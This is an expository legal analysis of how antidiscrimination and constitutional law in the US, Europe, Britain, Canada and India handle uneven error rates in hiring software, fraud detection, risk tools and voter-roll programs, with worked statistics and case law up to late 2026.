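*Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, warns that this order of proof may not work well for AI. An employer can say that its system is designed to serve a business need, and once everyone uses AI, it becomes hard to argue that a method without AI would do as well. But the alternative can be a better version of the same system. The chapter gives the example of a résumé-screening program that Amazon built but never used, which marked down women. If a company knew about such a fault, the obvious alternative would be to correct it. In the hospital case, Obermeyer and colleagues corrected the fault by predicting illness instead of cost.

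### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted guidelines on hiring tests. In the edition from the EEOC (2024), they say that agencies will generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. This test and a significance test can disagree in both directions:

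| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio | Chance of so large a gap if the true rates are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 20 of 40 (50%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 0.70 | about 27% |
| Large employer | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 4,700 of 10,000 (47%) | 0.94 | about 1 in 45,000 |

The small employer fails the four-fifths rule with a gap that could easily be due to chance, while the large employer passes with a gap that is almost certainly real. Under the guidelines, a large gap may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. Agencies may then look at a longer period or at similar uses elsewhere. A smaller gap can count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms".

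The rule also works badly for rare penalties. One version of the invented election program wrongly flagged 2.3% of eligible majority speakers and 8.1% of eligible minority speakers. If we count passing the check as being selected, the selection rates are 97.7% and 91.9%. Their ratio is 0.94, which easily passes the rule, yet a minority speaker is three and a half times as likely to be wrongly flagged. An auditor of a system that imposes penalties should compare the penalty rates directly.

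Under the guidelines, agencies usually do not challenge individual stages of a hiring process if the whole process has no adverse impact. The Supreme Court took a stricter view in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), where 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones, but the Court held that this did not excuse the test. An employer therefore cannot rely on balanced final results to defend an AI system that screens people out at an early stage.

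### When is a language group protected?

Title VII doesn't mention language or accent, so a speaker who is treated worse has to connect the language to something the law protects, usually national origin, race or ethnicity.

The EEOC's 1980 guidelines define national origin discrimination to include discrimination based on the "linguistic characteristics" of a national origin group. Manuel Fragante, a Filipino immigrant in Honolulu, scored highest of 721 people on a written test for a clerk's job at the vehicle licensing office, but the office rejected him because of his accent. In 1989 a federal appeals court recognised that accent and national origin are closely linked, and said an employer may reject someone for an accent only if it materially interferes with the job. Fragante still lost, because the court accepted that the public would have trouble understanding him.

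Under that test, an employer would have to show that colleagues or customers can't understand the applicant. A transcription program's failure to understand the applicant is weak evidence of that, unless the job consists of talking to the program.

The EEOC plans to rescind the 1980 guidelines, according to *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority* in Today's General Counsel. Rescinding them would not overturn the court decisions.

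British law protects ethnic and national origins, and in *Mandla v Dowell Lee* (1983) the House of Lords listed a common language among the features that can help distinguish an ethnic group. The EU's Race Equality Directive covers racial or ethnic origin. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a single criterion, such as country of birth, cannot by itself establish a person's ethnic origin.

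Some dialect groups fall outside these laws. Language models that describe Bavarian speakers as uneducated are biased, but Bavarians would struggle to show that they are an ethnic group. In 2010, a labour court in Stuttgart ruled that East Germans are not an ethnic group. The case concerned a woman whose rejected job application came back marked "Ossi", slang for an East German. An auditor who finds a gap between dialects should therefore also report how closely each dialect matches an ethnic or national group.

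### New York City's audit law

New York's Local Law 144 uses the same calculation as the four-fifths rule but sets no minimum ratio. An employer can therefore publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though the published ratio may become evidence in a lawsuit under other laws.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draws on experience conducting these audits, argues that an effective external audit must reach a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, so that others can act on it.

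The required categories are sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit can omit age, disability and language. The auditor may also leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids unreliable ratios, but the smallest communities may not appear in the published results.

Few employers seem to comply. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. Some of the other employers may have had no tool that the law covers, and employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but the city has rarely looked for violations. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least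 17 potential problems at the same companies.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). Disparate impact remains part of Title VII, because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. But the order directed agencies to give such cases low priority, and several have gone further.

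In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close every disparate-impact investigation. One of them concerned Leah Cross, an Amazon delivery driver who said the company's quotas left no time for bathroom breaks and that this was harder on women. Cross sued the EEOC, but a judge dismissed the case that November because she had no standing to challenge the agency's choice of investigations. The judge noted that she could sue Amazon directly, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.

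In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The Education Department did the same in July 2026 (ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also given up such cases, arguing that they exceed its authority and in effect make companies take account of race (Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

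These changes matter a great deal for language groups. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a case about Alabama's English-only driving test, the Supreme Court held that individuals cannot sue to enforce Title VI's disparate-impact rules. Only the government can, so people have little recourse when an agency drops the rules.

The four-fifths rule may soon be withdrawn too. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind, effective January 2027, the agency's interpretation of the hiring guidelines. The agency has sent the proposal to the White House for review (Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The EEOC said the change would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines, but the federal government's personnel office, OPM, has already removed them from its own hiring rules.

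In July the EEOC (2026) also proposed, by a 2–1 vote, to stop collecting employers' reports on the make-up of their workforces. According to Seyfarth, Commissioner Kotagal, who voted against the proposal, argued that disparate-impact analysis requires such data. Without the reports, outside auditors would lose one of their few sources of recorded group labels.

The Supreme Court may decide how much of the disparate-impact doctrine remains in force. Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that a disparate-impact case is on its way to the Court and could have effects across employment law.

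### Quotas, or no remedy?

The Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the government on the law, makes the administration's case most fully in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It argues that nearly every hiring practice has an uneven effect on some group, that employers can't be sure which practices a court will accept, and that proving a test is valid is expensive. The guidelines list up to 34 "essential" items of documentation for a single type of study. The office concludes that the safest course for employers is to equalize results by choosing people by race, so the law pushes them into the discrimination it is meant to prevent.

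Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled that discarding them was itself discrimination.

The office concludes that disparate impact should serve only to uncover practices that are probably intentional discrimination. Employers would need to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The office would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related.

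*Ricci* shows that employers do face this pressure, but New Haven lost, so the law already forbids that response. The 1991 amendments also bar employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race, sex or national origin. One repair for the election program was a threshold of 76 for minority speakers and 70 for everyone else. Equivalent thresholds in hiring would be illegal in the United States, but an employer could still buy better transcription software, which does not adjust scores by race.

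In the hiring records that Bommasani and colleagues studied, only about 11% of positions failed the four-fifths rule for Black applicants, so the claim that nearly every practice is at risk also seems too strong. The share may be higher elsewhere, because pymetrics built the models behind those records with the rule in mind.

Defenders of disparate impact argue that without it, unintended bias has no remedy. Transcription software, for example, can fail on a minority's accent because developers trained it on too few of that group's voices, even if nobody dislikes the group. The lack of a remedy is a particular problem with AI. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter asks whether the intent that counts would be that of the people whose past decisions make up the training data, the developers or the users. A system's results are much easier to observe than intent.

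*Griggs* supports the defenders, since the Court ruled against Duke Power despite a finding that the company had not intended to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that there was a serious possibility it had, noting that the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point about the history, but the Court said that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation".

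Even on the office's reading, an audit could help an applicant, because the office accepts that refusing an equally effective alternative can support an inference of intent to discriminate. An employer that had seen the transcription figures and turned down a better system at the same price would have trouble explaining why. If the better system cost more, the applicant would probably lose, however large the gap in error rates.

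The office's opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. Former agency leaders have called it a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). An employer that stopped checking its tools because of the opinion could still lose a private lawsuit.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, is suing Workday, whose AI software many large employers use to screen applicants. He says the software unlawfully rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal court in California ruled that Workday could be liable as its customers' agent if they had handed part of their hiring decisions to its software (Cooley, *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability*, 2024). Until then, a software company could argue that only the employer was responsible.

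In 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action. In January 2026 Workday argued that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, as two appeals courts have held, according to HR Dive. In March the judge let disparate-impact claims proceed (Law360's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026)). The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not address the age law, so it does not undermine this part of the case. In November Workday asked the court to break up the collective, and a hearing is set for 9 March 2027. Mills puts the collective at 15,000 people. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

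The case also shows how hard it is to get a company's own figures. Maatman and colleagues report that in May 2026 a magistrate judge allowed Workday to withhold its bias-testing data. Attorney-client privilege applied because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, because Workday did not control them. Workday did have to produce its own workforce reports, including the kind that the EEOC wants to abolish, because it uses the same tools to hire its staff.

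In an essay in *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues), former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows urges employers to test hiring tools on their own data and keep monitoring them. This is sensible, but companies have good reason to run such tests through their lawyers, and outsiders may then never see the results. Audits based on outputs alone may be the only evidence that rejected applicants can get.

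### State laws

State laws are becoming more important as federal agencies withdraw. In June 2026 the judge in the Workday case allowed claims under California's employment law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Applicants in other states may be able to sue under California law.

California's regulations on automated decisions in employment took effect in October 2025. They make an employer's bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case, and require employers to keep records of automated decisions for four years. California also bars employers from rejecting people for an accent unless the accent materially interferes with the job. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for a protected group. New Jersey adopted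 detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025. According to Mills, Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 2026, prevents employers from defending against a discrimination claim on the grounds that an AI system made the decision.

In 2024, Colorado passed the broadest law. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including disparate impact. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, amid efforts to rewrite it. President Trump criticised the law in a December 2025 order that set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws. The law's requirements may have changed since it passed, so anyone relying on it would need to check the current text.

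### Europe: statistics as proof

European law also lets a statistical gap shift the burden of proof, but it generally demands a stronger justification. The operator has to show that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Part of that test is whether a less harmful alternative exists.

The leading case on statistics is *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2007. Eighteen Roma children from the city of Ostrava had gone to special schools for pupils with learning difficulties. Their lawyers collected figures from head teachers showing that about 50% of the city's Roma pupils attended such schools, compared with 1.8% of other pupils, a ratio of about 27 to 1. The government questioned the figures but offered none of its own.

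A smaller panel had rejected the claim in 2006, but the Grand Chamber reversed that decision by 13 votes to 4. It held that statistics can establish a presumption of indirect discrimination if they appear reliable and significant on critical examination, and that the children did not have to prove intent. The government relied on the psychological tests used to place pupils. The court found a danger that the tests were biased because they did not account for the Roma children's particular circumstances.

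The figures were placement rates, not error rates, because no one had established which children had been wrongly placed. As in West Bengal, the gap was so large that the authorities had to explain it convincingly, and doubts about the tests weakened their explanation.

A Dutch case shows how ordinary-looking criteria can have the same effect. Students in the Netherlands get a larger grant if they live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, the student finance agency DUO used a risk score to help decide whose address to check. The score was higher for students who were young, attended vocational education or lived close to their parents. It did not use ethnicity, but all three criteria were more common among students with a non-European migration background.

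The first public sign came from lawyers who had represented 376 students in fraud cases. Dutch journalists reported in 2023 that 367 of these students had a migration background. The figure comes from appeals, so it is weak evidence of how often the agency accused each group. But in March 2024 the accountancy firm PwC concluded in an official investigation that the checks had discriminated indirectly, and the government apologised. The Dutch data protection authority also found the method discriminatory, and said that DUO had used it in selecting about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022. The government later set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students.

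DUO did not hold data on students' origins. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, examined the scores of more than 250,000 students with a program that looks for clusters of students with unusually high scores, without using ethnicity data. The clusters matched the disparities that national statistics had already shown. An agency with no ethnicity data could use this method to decide where to look, but would still need group labels to measure the gap.

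### The duty to check

A British public body can break equality law even if no one proves that its software is biased. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), a challenge to the force's use of live face recognition, the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had failed in this duty because it had never tried to find out whether the software had an unacceptable bias by race or sex.

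According to the force's figures, over about a year the system produced 188 alerts about men, of which 124 (66%) were wrong, and 102 about women, of which 84 (82%) were wrong. The police said that two women on the watchlist had faces that were unusually easy to match with other people's. Nobody could calculate separate false positive rates for men and women, because the system deleted the faces of people who did not trigger an alert.

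The manufacturer had refused to disclose its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The court understood the reason but held that the police still had to meet their duty. A public body that cannot see the training data can commission a test of the system's outputs, as the Home Office later did with the National Physical Laboratory.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places a similar duty on companies that develop high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and public benefits. They must examine their training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them.

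Testing for ethnic bias usually requires data on people's ethnicity, which EU privacy law strictly limits. The Act therefore lets these companies process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

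The Act as passed set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and policing, so a company or auditor should check whether a later amendment has changed the date. The Act does not specify which error rate to compare or how large a gap is acceptable, so those questions still have to be settled case by case under equality law.

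## When is an uneven error rate a constitutional question?

Constitutions mostly bind governments. Faulty hiring software at a private company usually falls under statutes such as Title VII, but similar faults in software used by a benefits agency or an election office can also breach the constitution. Constitutional claims about errors generally rest on equality or fair procedure. Equality guarantees prohibit the state from treating people worse because of characteristics such as race or religion. Fair procedure, which US law calls due process, requires the state to tell people what it plans to take from them and to hear their side.

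### The official's case and the voter's reply

Officials can make a good case for tolerating errors. Any roll of millions of people contains mistakes. In the invented election office's North district, the program wrongly flags 4% of eligible voters, a review by clerks cuts this to 0.8%, and anyone still affected can appeal. Leaving the roll alone would keep 500 ineligible names on it. Clerks who checked all 10,000 entries by hand would also make errors, and theirs would probably be less consistent and harder to trace. If an agency had to wait until it made no errors, or made them equally often in every community, it could never revise a roll, assess a tax or pay a benefit. On this view, a low average error rate with a working appeal is good administration, and judges should step in only when a whole system fails.

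The constitutional argument is that the state owes each person equal treatment and a fair procedure. A low average error rate does not help someone who has lost their vote to an error, and if the errors fall mainly on one community, the average mostly reflects how the system treats everyone else.

Appeals don't fully solve this problem, because they burden the voter, who has to find the documents, travel to the hearing and lose a day's pay to correct the state's mistake. Suppose a program wrongly flags 1% of the 90,000 eligible voters in group A and 11% of the 10,000 in group B.

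| | Group A | Group B | B's risk compared with A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged | 900 (1%) | 1,100 (11%) | 11 times |
| Still off the roll if appeals restore 80% in both groups | 180 (0.2%) | 220 (2.2%) | 11 times |
| Still off the roll if appeals restore 80% in A and 60% in B | 180 (0.2%) | 440 (4.4%) | 22 times |

Appeals that work equally well for everyone reduce the harm in both groups but leave the ratio between them unchanged. If members of group B struggle with the language of the forms, appeals make the ratio worse. Even if every appeal succeeded, members of group B would have to attend 1,100 hearings and members of group A only 900, although group A has nine times as many people.

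Both sides accept that a system will make some errors. They disagree about whether to judge it by its average error rate or by the risk to the people it treats worst, and about whether an appeal remedies an error or adds to the harm.

### Why US equality law asks about intent

The US Constitution guarantees everyone "the equal protection of the laws", but the Supreme Court has read this guarantee narrowly. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C. challenged a written test that they failed about four times as often as white applicants. The Court held that an uneven effect can be evidence of discrimination but does not violate the Constitution by itself. The applicants had to show that officials had a discriminatory purpose. The justices worried that a rule based on effects alone would cast doubt on many taxes, welfare rules and licences that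 burden poor people more than rich people, and therefore often burden Black people more than white people.

Officials can know about an uneven effect without having a discriminatory purpose. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Court upheld a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans for public jobs, although over 98% of the state's veterans were men. The Court said a discriminatory purpose would mean that lawmakers chose the rule "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it. By this standard, an American police chief who knew that a face recognition threshold was biased, but kept it because it produced more leads, would probably not have violated equal protection.

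The hardest case for a constitutional claim based on statistics is *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). Warren McCleskey, a Black man, faced execution in Georgia for killing a white police officer. His lawyers relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases by David Baldus and colleagues. Juries had imposed the death penalty in 11% of cases with white victims and 1% of cases with Black victims. After adjusting for 39 other factors, the researchers found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white.

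The Court assumed the study was sound but still rejected the claim, five to four. McCleskey had to prove that the people who decided his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose. The majority reasoned that every jury is different, that each sentence depends on many facts, and that the state can't call jurors years later to explain themselves.

Those reasons apply poorly to software. A single program applies the same rules to everyone, an investigator can run it again, and the agency can say who chose the rules and why. A court could therefore draw firmer conclusions from a program's pattern of flags than from sentences imposed by hundreds of juries. But the challenger would still have to prove a discriminatory purpose, and a rule about spelling can produce a large gap in error rates even if nobody intended it.

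### When numbers shift the burden

Some patterns are so stark that courts infer a discriminatory purpose from them. In the 1880s, San Francisco required official permission to run a laundry in a wooden building. Officials refused about 200 Chinese owners and approved all but one of about 80 others. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the Supreme Court held that officials had unconstitutionally discriminated in applying a neutral law.

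*Castaneda v. Partida* (1977) put such an inference into numbers. Rodrigo Partida, a Mexican American man, challenged the grand jury that had indicted him in Hidalgo County, Texas. Mexican Americans were 79.1% of the county's population. Over 11 years, the county summoned 870 people for grand jury service, of whom 339 were Mexican American. If ethnicity had played no part, each person summoned would have had a 79.1% chance of being Mexican American:

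expected number = 870 × 0.791 = 688

standard deviation = √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) = 12.0

shortfall = (688 − 339) / 12.0 = about 29 standard deviations

The Court noted that social scientists start to doubt that a selection was random when the result differs from the expected number by two or three standard deviations. The probability of a difference of 29 standard deviations arising by chance is less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰.

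Not everyone in the population could serve, since jurors had to be able to read and write. The Court considered a comparison that counted only adults with some schooling, about 65% of whom were Mexican American. With that percentage, the expected number is 566 and the shortfall is still 16 standard deviations.

To shift the burden of proof to the state, Partida had to show that the group was recognisable and treated differently by the law, that the county had substantially under-represented it over a significant period, and that the selection method was open to abuse. Texas met the last condition by letting commissioners pick names personally. The state then had to explain the gap, but it called none of the commissioners to testify. The Supreme Court did not accept as an answer a lower court's reasoning that officials in a county largely run by Mexican Americans would not discriminate against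 Mexican Americans.

The evidence had the same weaknesses as many audits. Group labels were inferred from Spanish surnames, and the evidence showed a gap in selection rates, not in errors, because nobody had established who ought to have been summoned. The gap in selection rates was good enough because most adults qualified for jury service and the adjustment for schooling allowed for the main exception. In *McCleskey*, by contrast, the Court thought that too many legitimate differences between crimes could affect the sentence.

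A program that checks voters' eligibility falls between these two cases. Most people on a roll are eligible, but outdated entries may be more common in some places. An auditor can handle this as the Court handled schooling, by making the assumption most favourable to the state and checking whether the gap remains. The calculation for West Bengal, which treated every flag on a Hindu voter as a mistake, works the same way. Even so, an American agency could answer that its program matched names without using race or religion. If the court accepted that this explained the gap, the challenger would again need evidence of intent.

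### The risk of a wrong decision

Due process offers a route that requires neither intent nor a protected group. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), George Eldridge argued that the government should have given him a hearing before it stopped his disability benefits. The Supreme Court said that judges should weigh three things:

- how much the person stands to lose
- the "risk of an erroneous deprivation" under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it
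- the government's interest, including what the safeguard would cost.

The second of these makes an error rate legal evidence. The Court didn't say which error rate, and the parties in *Mathews* disagreed about the denominator. Officials had reversed 58.6% of appealed decisions by one count, and only 3.3% of all decisions by another. The Court remarked that bare statistics rarely settle whether a procedure is fair. It ruled against Eldridge, mainly because the agency relied on doctors' reports, which the Court considered fairly reliable, and because he could have a full hearing later and recover any money owed.

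We can apply the test to the election program. In North, the clerks reviewed 780 flags and cleared 300 eligible voters. If reviewing a flag costs £10, the review costs £7,800, or £26 for each eligible voter cleared. An election office would struggle to argue that a vote is worth less than £26.

*Mathews* also contains the best authority for the official's side. The Court wrote that procedures should suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". If a program has a 2% error rate overall and an 11% rate for a minority, the agency will rely on the 2% figure. The minority's lawyers could reply that the risk should be measured among the people the rule affects in the same way, such as voters whose names a program converted from another script. They could also cite *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), where the Court held that a hearing must suit the abilities and circumstances of the people involved.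 Someone who can't read a notice has a much worse chance of correcting a mistake.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency put this test to work on an automated system. In October 2013 the agency introduced MiDAS, a program that looked for fraud among people claiming unemployment benefits:

1. The program compared each claim with what employers had reported. It could spread three months of earnings evenly over every week, so that someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March appeared to have been paid while unemployed.
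2. It sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account that they no longer checked.
3. If the person did not reply within about ten days, or gave an answer that the program treated as an admission, it recorded fraud.
4. The agency demanded repayment with penalties of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency stopped making these decisions automatically in 2015 and later reviewed them. About 85% of 40,195 fraud findings that the program made alone were wrong, as were about 44% of another 22,589 in which staff played some part. The two groups together included roughly 44,000 false findings.

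These figures are shares of the people accused, not of everyone who claimed benefits. If a million people had claimed benefits in that period (an invented number), the 34,000 false findings would have affected 3.4% of them, and an official could have described the system as 96.6% accurate. Under *Mathews*, the 85% figure is more revealing because it shows how little evidence supported each penalty.

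The other parts of the test also weigh against the agency. The people accused stood to lose wages and tax refunds, and many of them had little money. Involving staff may have cut the share of wrong findings by about half, though the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways. The agency's only real interest in leaving staff out was saving their time.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court let the due process claims against agency officials proceed but rejected the other constitutional claims, including an equal protection claim. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that people could seek damages from the state for violating the state constitution's due process guarantee, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that year. The claimants did not have to show that the program treated any racial or language group worse. However, due process entitles people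 to a better procedure but not to equal error rates, so an agency could add a proper hearing and still wrongly accuse one group far more often than another.

### A risk tool that nobody had checked

Sometimes the state doesn't know whether its error rates are uneven. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences in Canada, challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people. A prisoner's results could affect their security level and chances of parole.

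In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled for Ewert by seven votes to two, but under a statute rather than the constitution. The statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The service had known of concerns about its assessment tools since 2000 and had kept using them without checking whether they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

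Ewert's constitutional claims failed for lack of evidence. He had shown that the tools might be less accurate for Indigenous people, but not that the tools overstated those people's risk or led to harsher treatment. An error-rate audit could have helped to provide the missing evidence. The Court recognised that the service was better placed to do the research, and said that it must at least find out whether the tools were biased or stop using them for Indigenous prisoners. As in *Bridges*, the British case on live face recognition, the public body lost because it had not checked for bias.

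### Equality and the vote in India

India's Constitution is more favourable to arguments based on effects. Article 14 guarantees equality before the law, and courts also use it to strike down arbitrary state action. Article 15 bars the state from discriminating on grounds such as religion, race, caste and sex, but does not mention language. Article 326 entitles every adult citizen to be on the electoral roll unless the law disqualifies them, for example for non-residence or a crime.

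In *Nitisha v. Union of India* (2021), the Supreme Court recognised indirect discrimination under Articles 14 and 15. The army had applied apparently neutral standards to women seeking permanent commissions, including fitness standards that men had met at a much younger age. The Court considered whether the rules burdened women disproportionately and reinforced their disadvantage, and did not require proof of intent. A challenger could use the same reasoning against a name-matching rule that mostly flags Muslims. A group defined only by language would find it easier to rely on Article 14's ban on arbitrary action.

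In *Lal Babu Hussein* (1995), which dealt directly with removals from the roll, the Supreme Court held that when a name is already on the roll, officials must presume that someone checked it properly before adding it. They may correct mistakes, but they must first tell the voter why they are suspicious and give the voter a reasonable chance to respond. A notice that says only "logical discrepancy" does not obviously meet that standard. Petitioners in a case about the revision in Delhi argue that the category is undefined and the notices are therefore arbitrary, according to *Supreme Court To Hear Plea Seeking Disclosure Of Voters Issued Notices* (Jain, 2026).

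### The judgment of May 2026

The Supreme Court gave its main ruling on the roll revisions in a case about Bihar, the first state to undergo one. The Commission had left about 6.5 million of Bihar's 78.9 million voters off the draft roll because it had received no form from them. After further additions and removals, the final roll had 74.2 million names. On 27 May, Chief Justice Kant (2026) upheld the revision for a two-judge bench in *Association For Democratic Reforms & Ors. Vs. Election Commission of India*. Verfassungsblog (2026) notes that Bihar had already voted and formed a new government.

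The bench tested whether the revision was proportionate. It asked whether the Commission had a legitimate purpose, whether its methods served that purpose, whether gentler methods would have worked, and whether it had struck a fair balance with the right to vote. The bench largely accepted the official's case. Kant wrote that proportionality "does not demand perfection", that some errors are unavoidable in so large an exercise, and that claims, objections and appeals could deal with individual exclusions. On gentler methods, the bench asked only whether the chosen method was clearly excessive, which was an easy test for the Commission to pass.

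The bench accepted part of the constitutional reply. Kant acknowledged that the work of challenging an exclusion could fall disproportionately on migrant workers, rural people and the poor. During the case, the Court had ordered the Commission to publish the names of the 6.5 million excluded people, with reasons, and to accept the widely held Aadhaar identity card. It had also told political parties to help voters with their forms and arranged for legal volunteers to do the same. The judgment relies on these safeguards, so it gives less support to a revision that lacks them.

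Kant also wrote that the data showed no disenfranchisement "so widespread or systemic" as to reveal a constitutional fault in the design. Error rates could therefore still be used as evidence in a later case. But the proportionality analysis considers voters as a whole without comparing communities, and none of the four questions the bench framed was about unequal effects on religious or language groups.

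The Commission had argued that the process was fair because no one had appealed against any of 366,000 later deletions. This is weak evidence, since people who are wrongly deleted may not appeal either.

Critics have focused on how the bench handled *Lal Babu Hussein*. Kant treated the 1995 ruling as covering disputes over individual voters, not a systematic check of the whole roll. Supreme Court Observer's *Bihar SIR Judgement* objects that the 1995 bench was dealing with a special revision, and had said that officials must follow the removal procedure in any special revision, "whether intensive or otherwise". Kant's judgment quotes that passage, so the objection is strong. The bench's best answer is its separate finding that the Bihar revision preserved the required notice and hearing in substance. That finding does not settle who bears the burden of proof. The critic reads the 1995 ruling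 as placing it on officials, whereas the bench allowed officials to ask existing voters for documents.

The same article argues that the Commission offered only general reasons, such as migration and unreported deaths, and no evidence that Bihar's recent rolls were inaccurate. The official's case needs such evidence, because it depends on showing that the old roll contained enough errors to justify the new ones. The article's remaining objection is that asking people enrolled after 2003 for more proof restricts the vote according to when they became citizens. This is less persuasive, because many of them were citizens by birth who had just turned 18.

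### What the Court has not decided

The judgment does not settle whether the Commission may use logical discrepancies to single out voters. On 28 October 2026, the Commission's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the Court had already examined and upheld every step of the revisions. Justice Bagchi, the other judge in the Bihar case, disagreed. The Commission had not initially used the category in Bihar, and the Court had allowed it in West Bengal only as an interim arrangement. "We have not finally adjudicated upon the legality of the logical discrepancy exercise," he said, according to Nagaland Post's *Legality of ‘logical discrepancy’ in voter rolls not decided* (2026). He added that these remarks were not conclusive either. By early December the Court had still not ruled on the question. Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the ECI’s Special Intensive Revision of Electoral Rolls* lists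 a West Bengal case, *Mostari Banu v. ECI*, among the pending challenges.

The Commission will probably rely on the Bihar judgment, which set a low bar for its choice of methods and would not require it to prove that better name matching was unavailable. The challengers can rely on another passage, in which Kant wrote that officials should not lightly disturb existing entries and need "cogent material" to act against them. Whether a spelling mismatch is cogent depends partly on its precision, meaning how often the people it flags are ineligible. In West Bengal, judicial officers restored more than half the people whose cases they considered. Krishnan reports in *Logical discrepancy but illogical interim orders?* that Kalyan Banerjee, a lawyer and member of parliament, told the Court that his own son had been under adjudication because Banerjee is the English form of Bandopadhyay.

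Until the Court rules, the deleted voters depend on appeals. In November, the Court gave their cases priority and put off appeals against people who are on the roll, which it said did not involve "any urgency", as Roy reports in *Supreme Court orders priority hearing of appeals for inclusion in voters list*. In effect, the Court treated wrongful exclusion as more pressing than wrongful inclusion. It also told the Commission to add tribunals, as the Commission had proposed, according to Jain, and to find them more suitable premises.

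The tribunals will need the help to finish on time. Official figures and the petitioners' estimate together suggest that the tribunals decided about 17,000 appeals between early August and late November, or some 160 a day. At that pace, the roughly 2.1 million remaining appeals by excluded voters would take about 36 years, though this is only a rough estimate because the petitioners' figure is rounded. In August the Court said that the tribunals should finish at least before the parliamentary elections of 2029 (Roy, in *Supreme Court seeks ECI data on appeals pending over voters' exclusion/inclusion*). To finish by spring 2029, they would have to work about 15 times as fast.

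Delay is especially harmful here because disability benefits can be paid later, but a missed vote can't be restored. Roy reports in *These are only by-elections* that in September the Court declined to move up a hearing on the pending appeals to before the 6 October by-elections in Nandigram and Rejinagar. Excluded voters there with pending appeals would probably have missed a second election that year.

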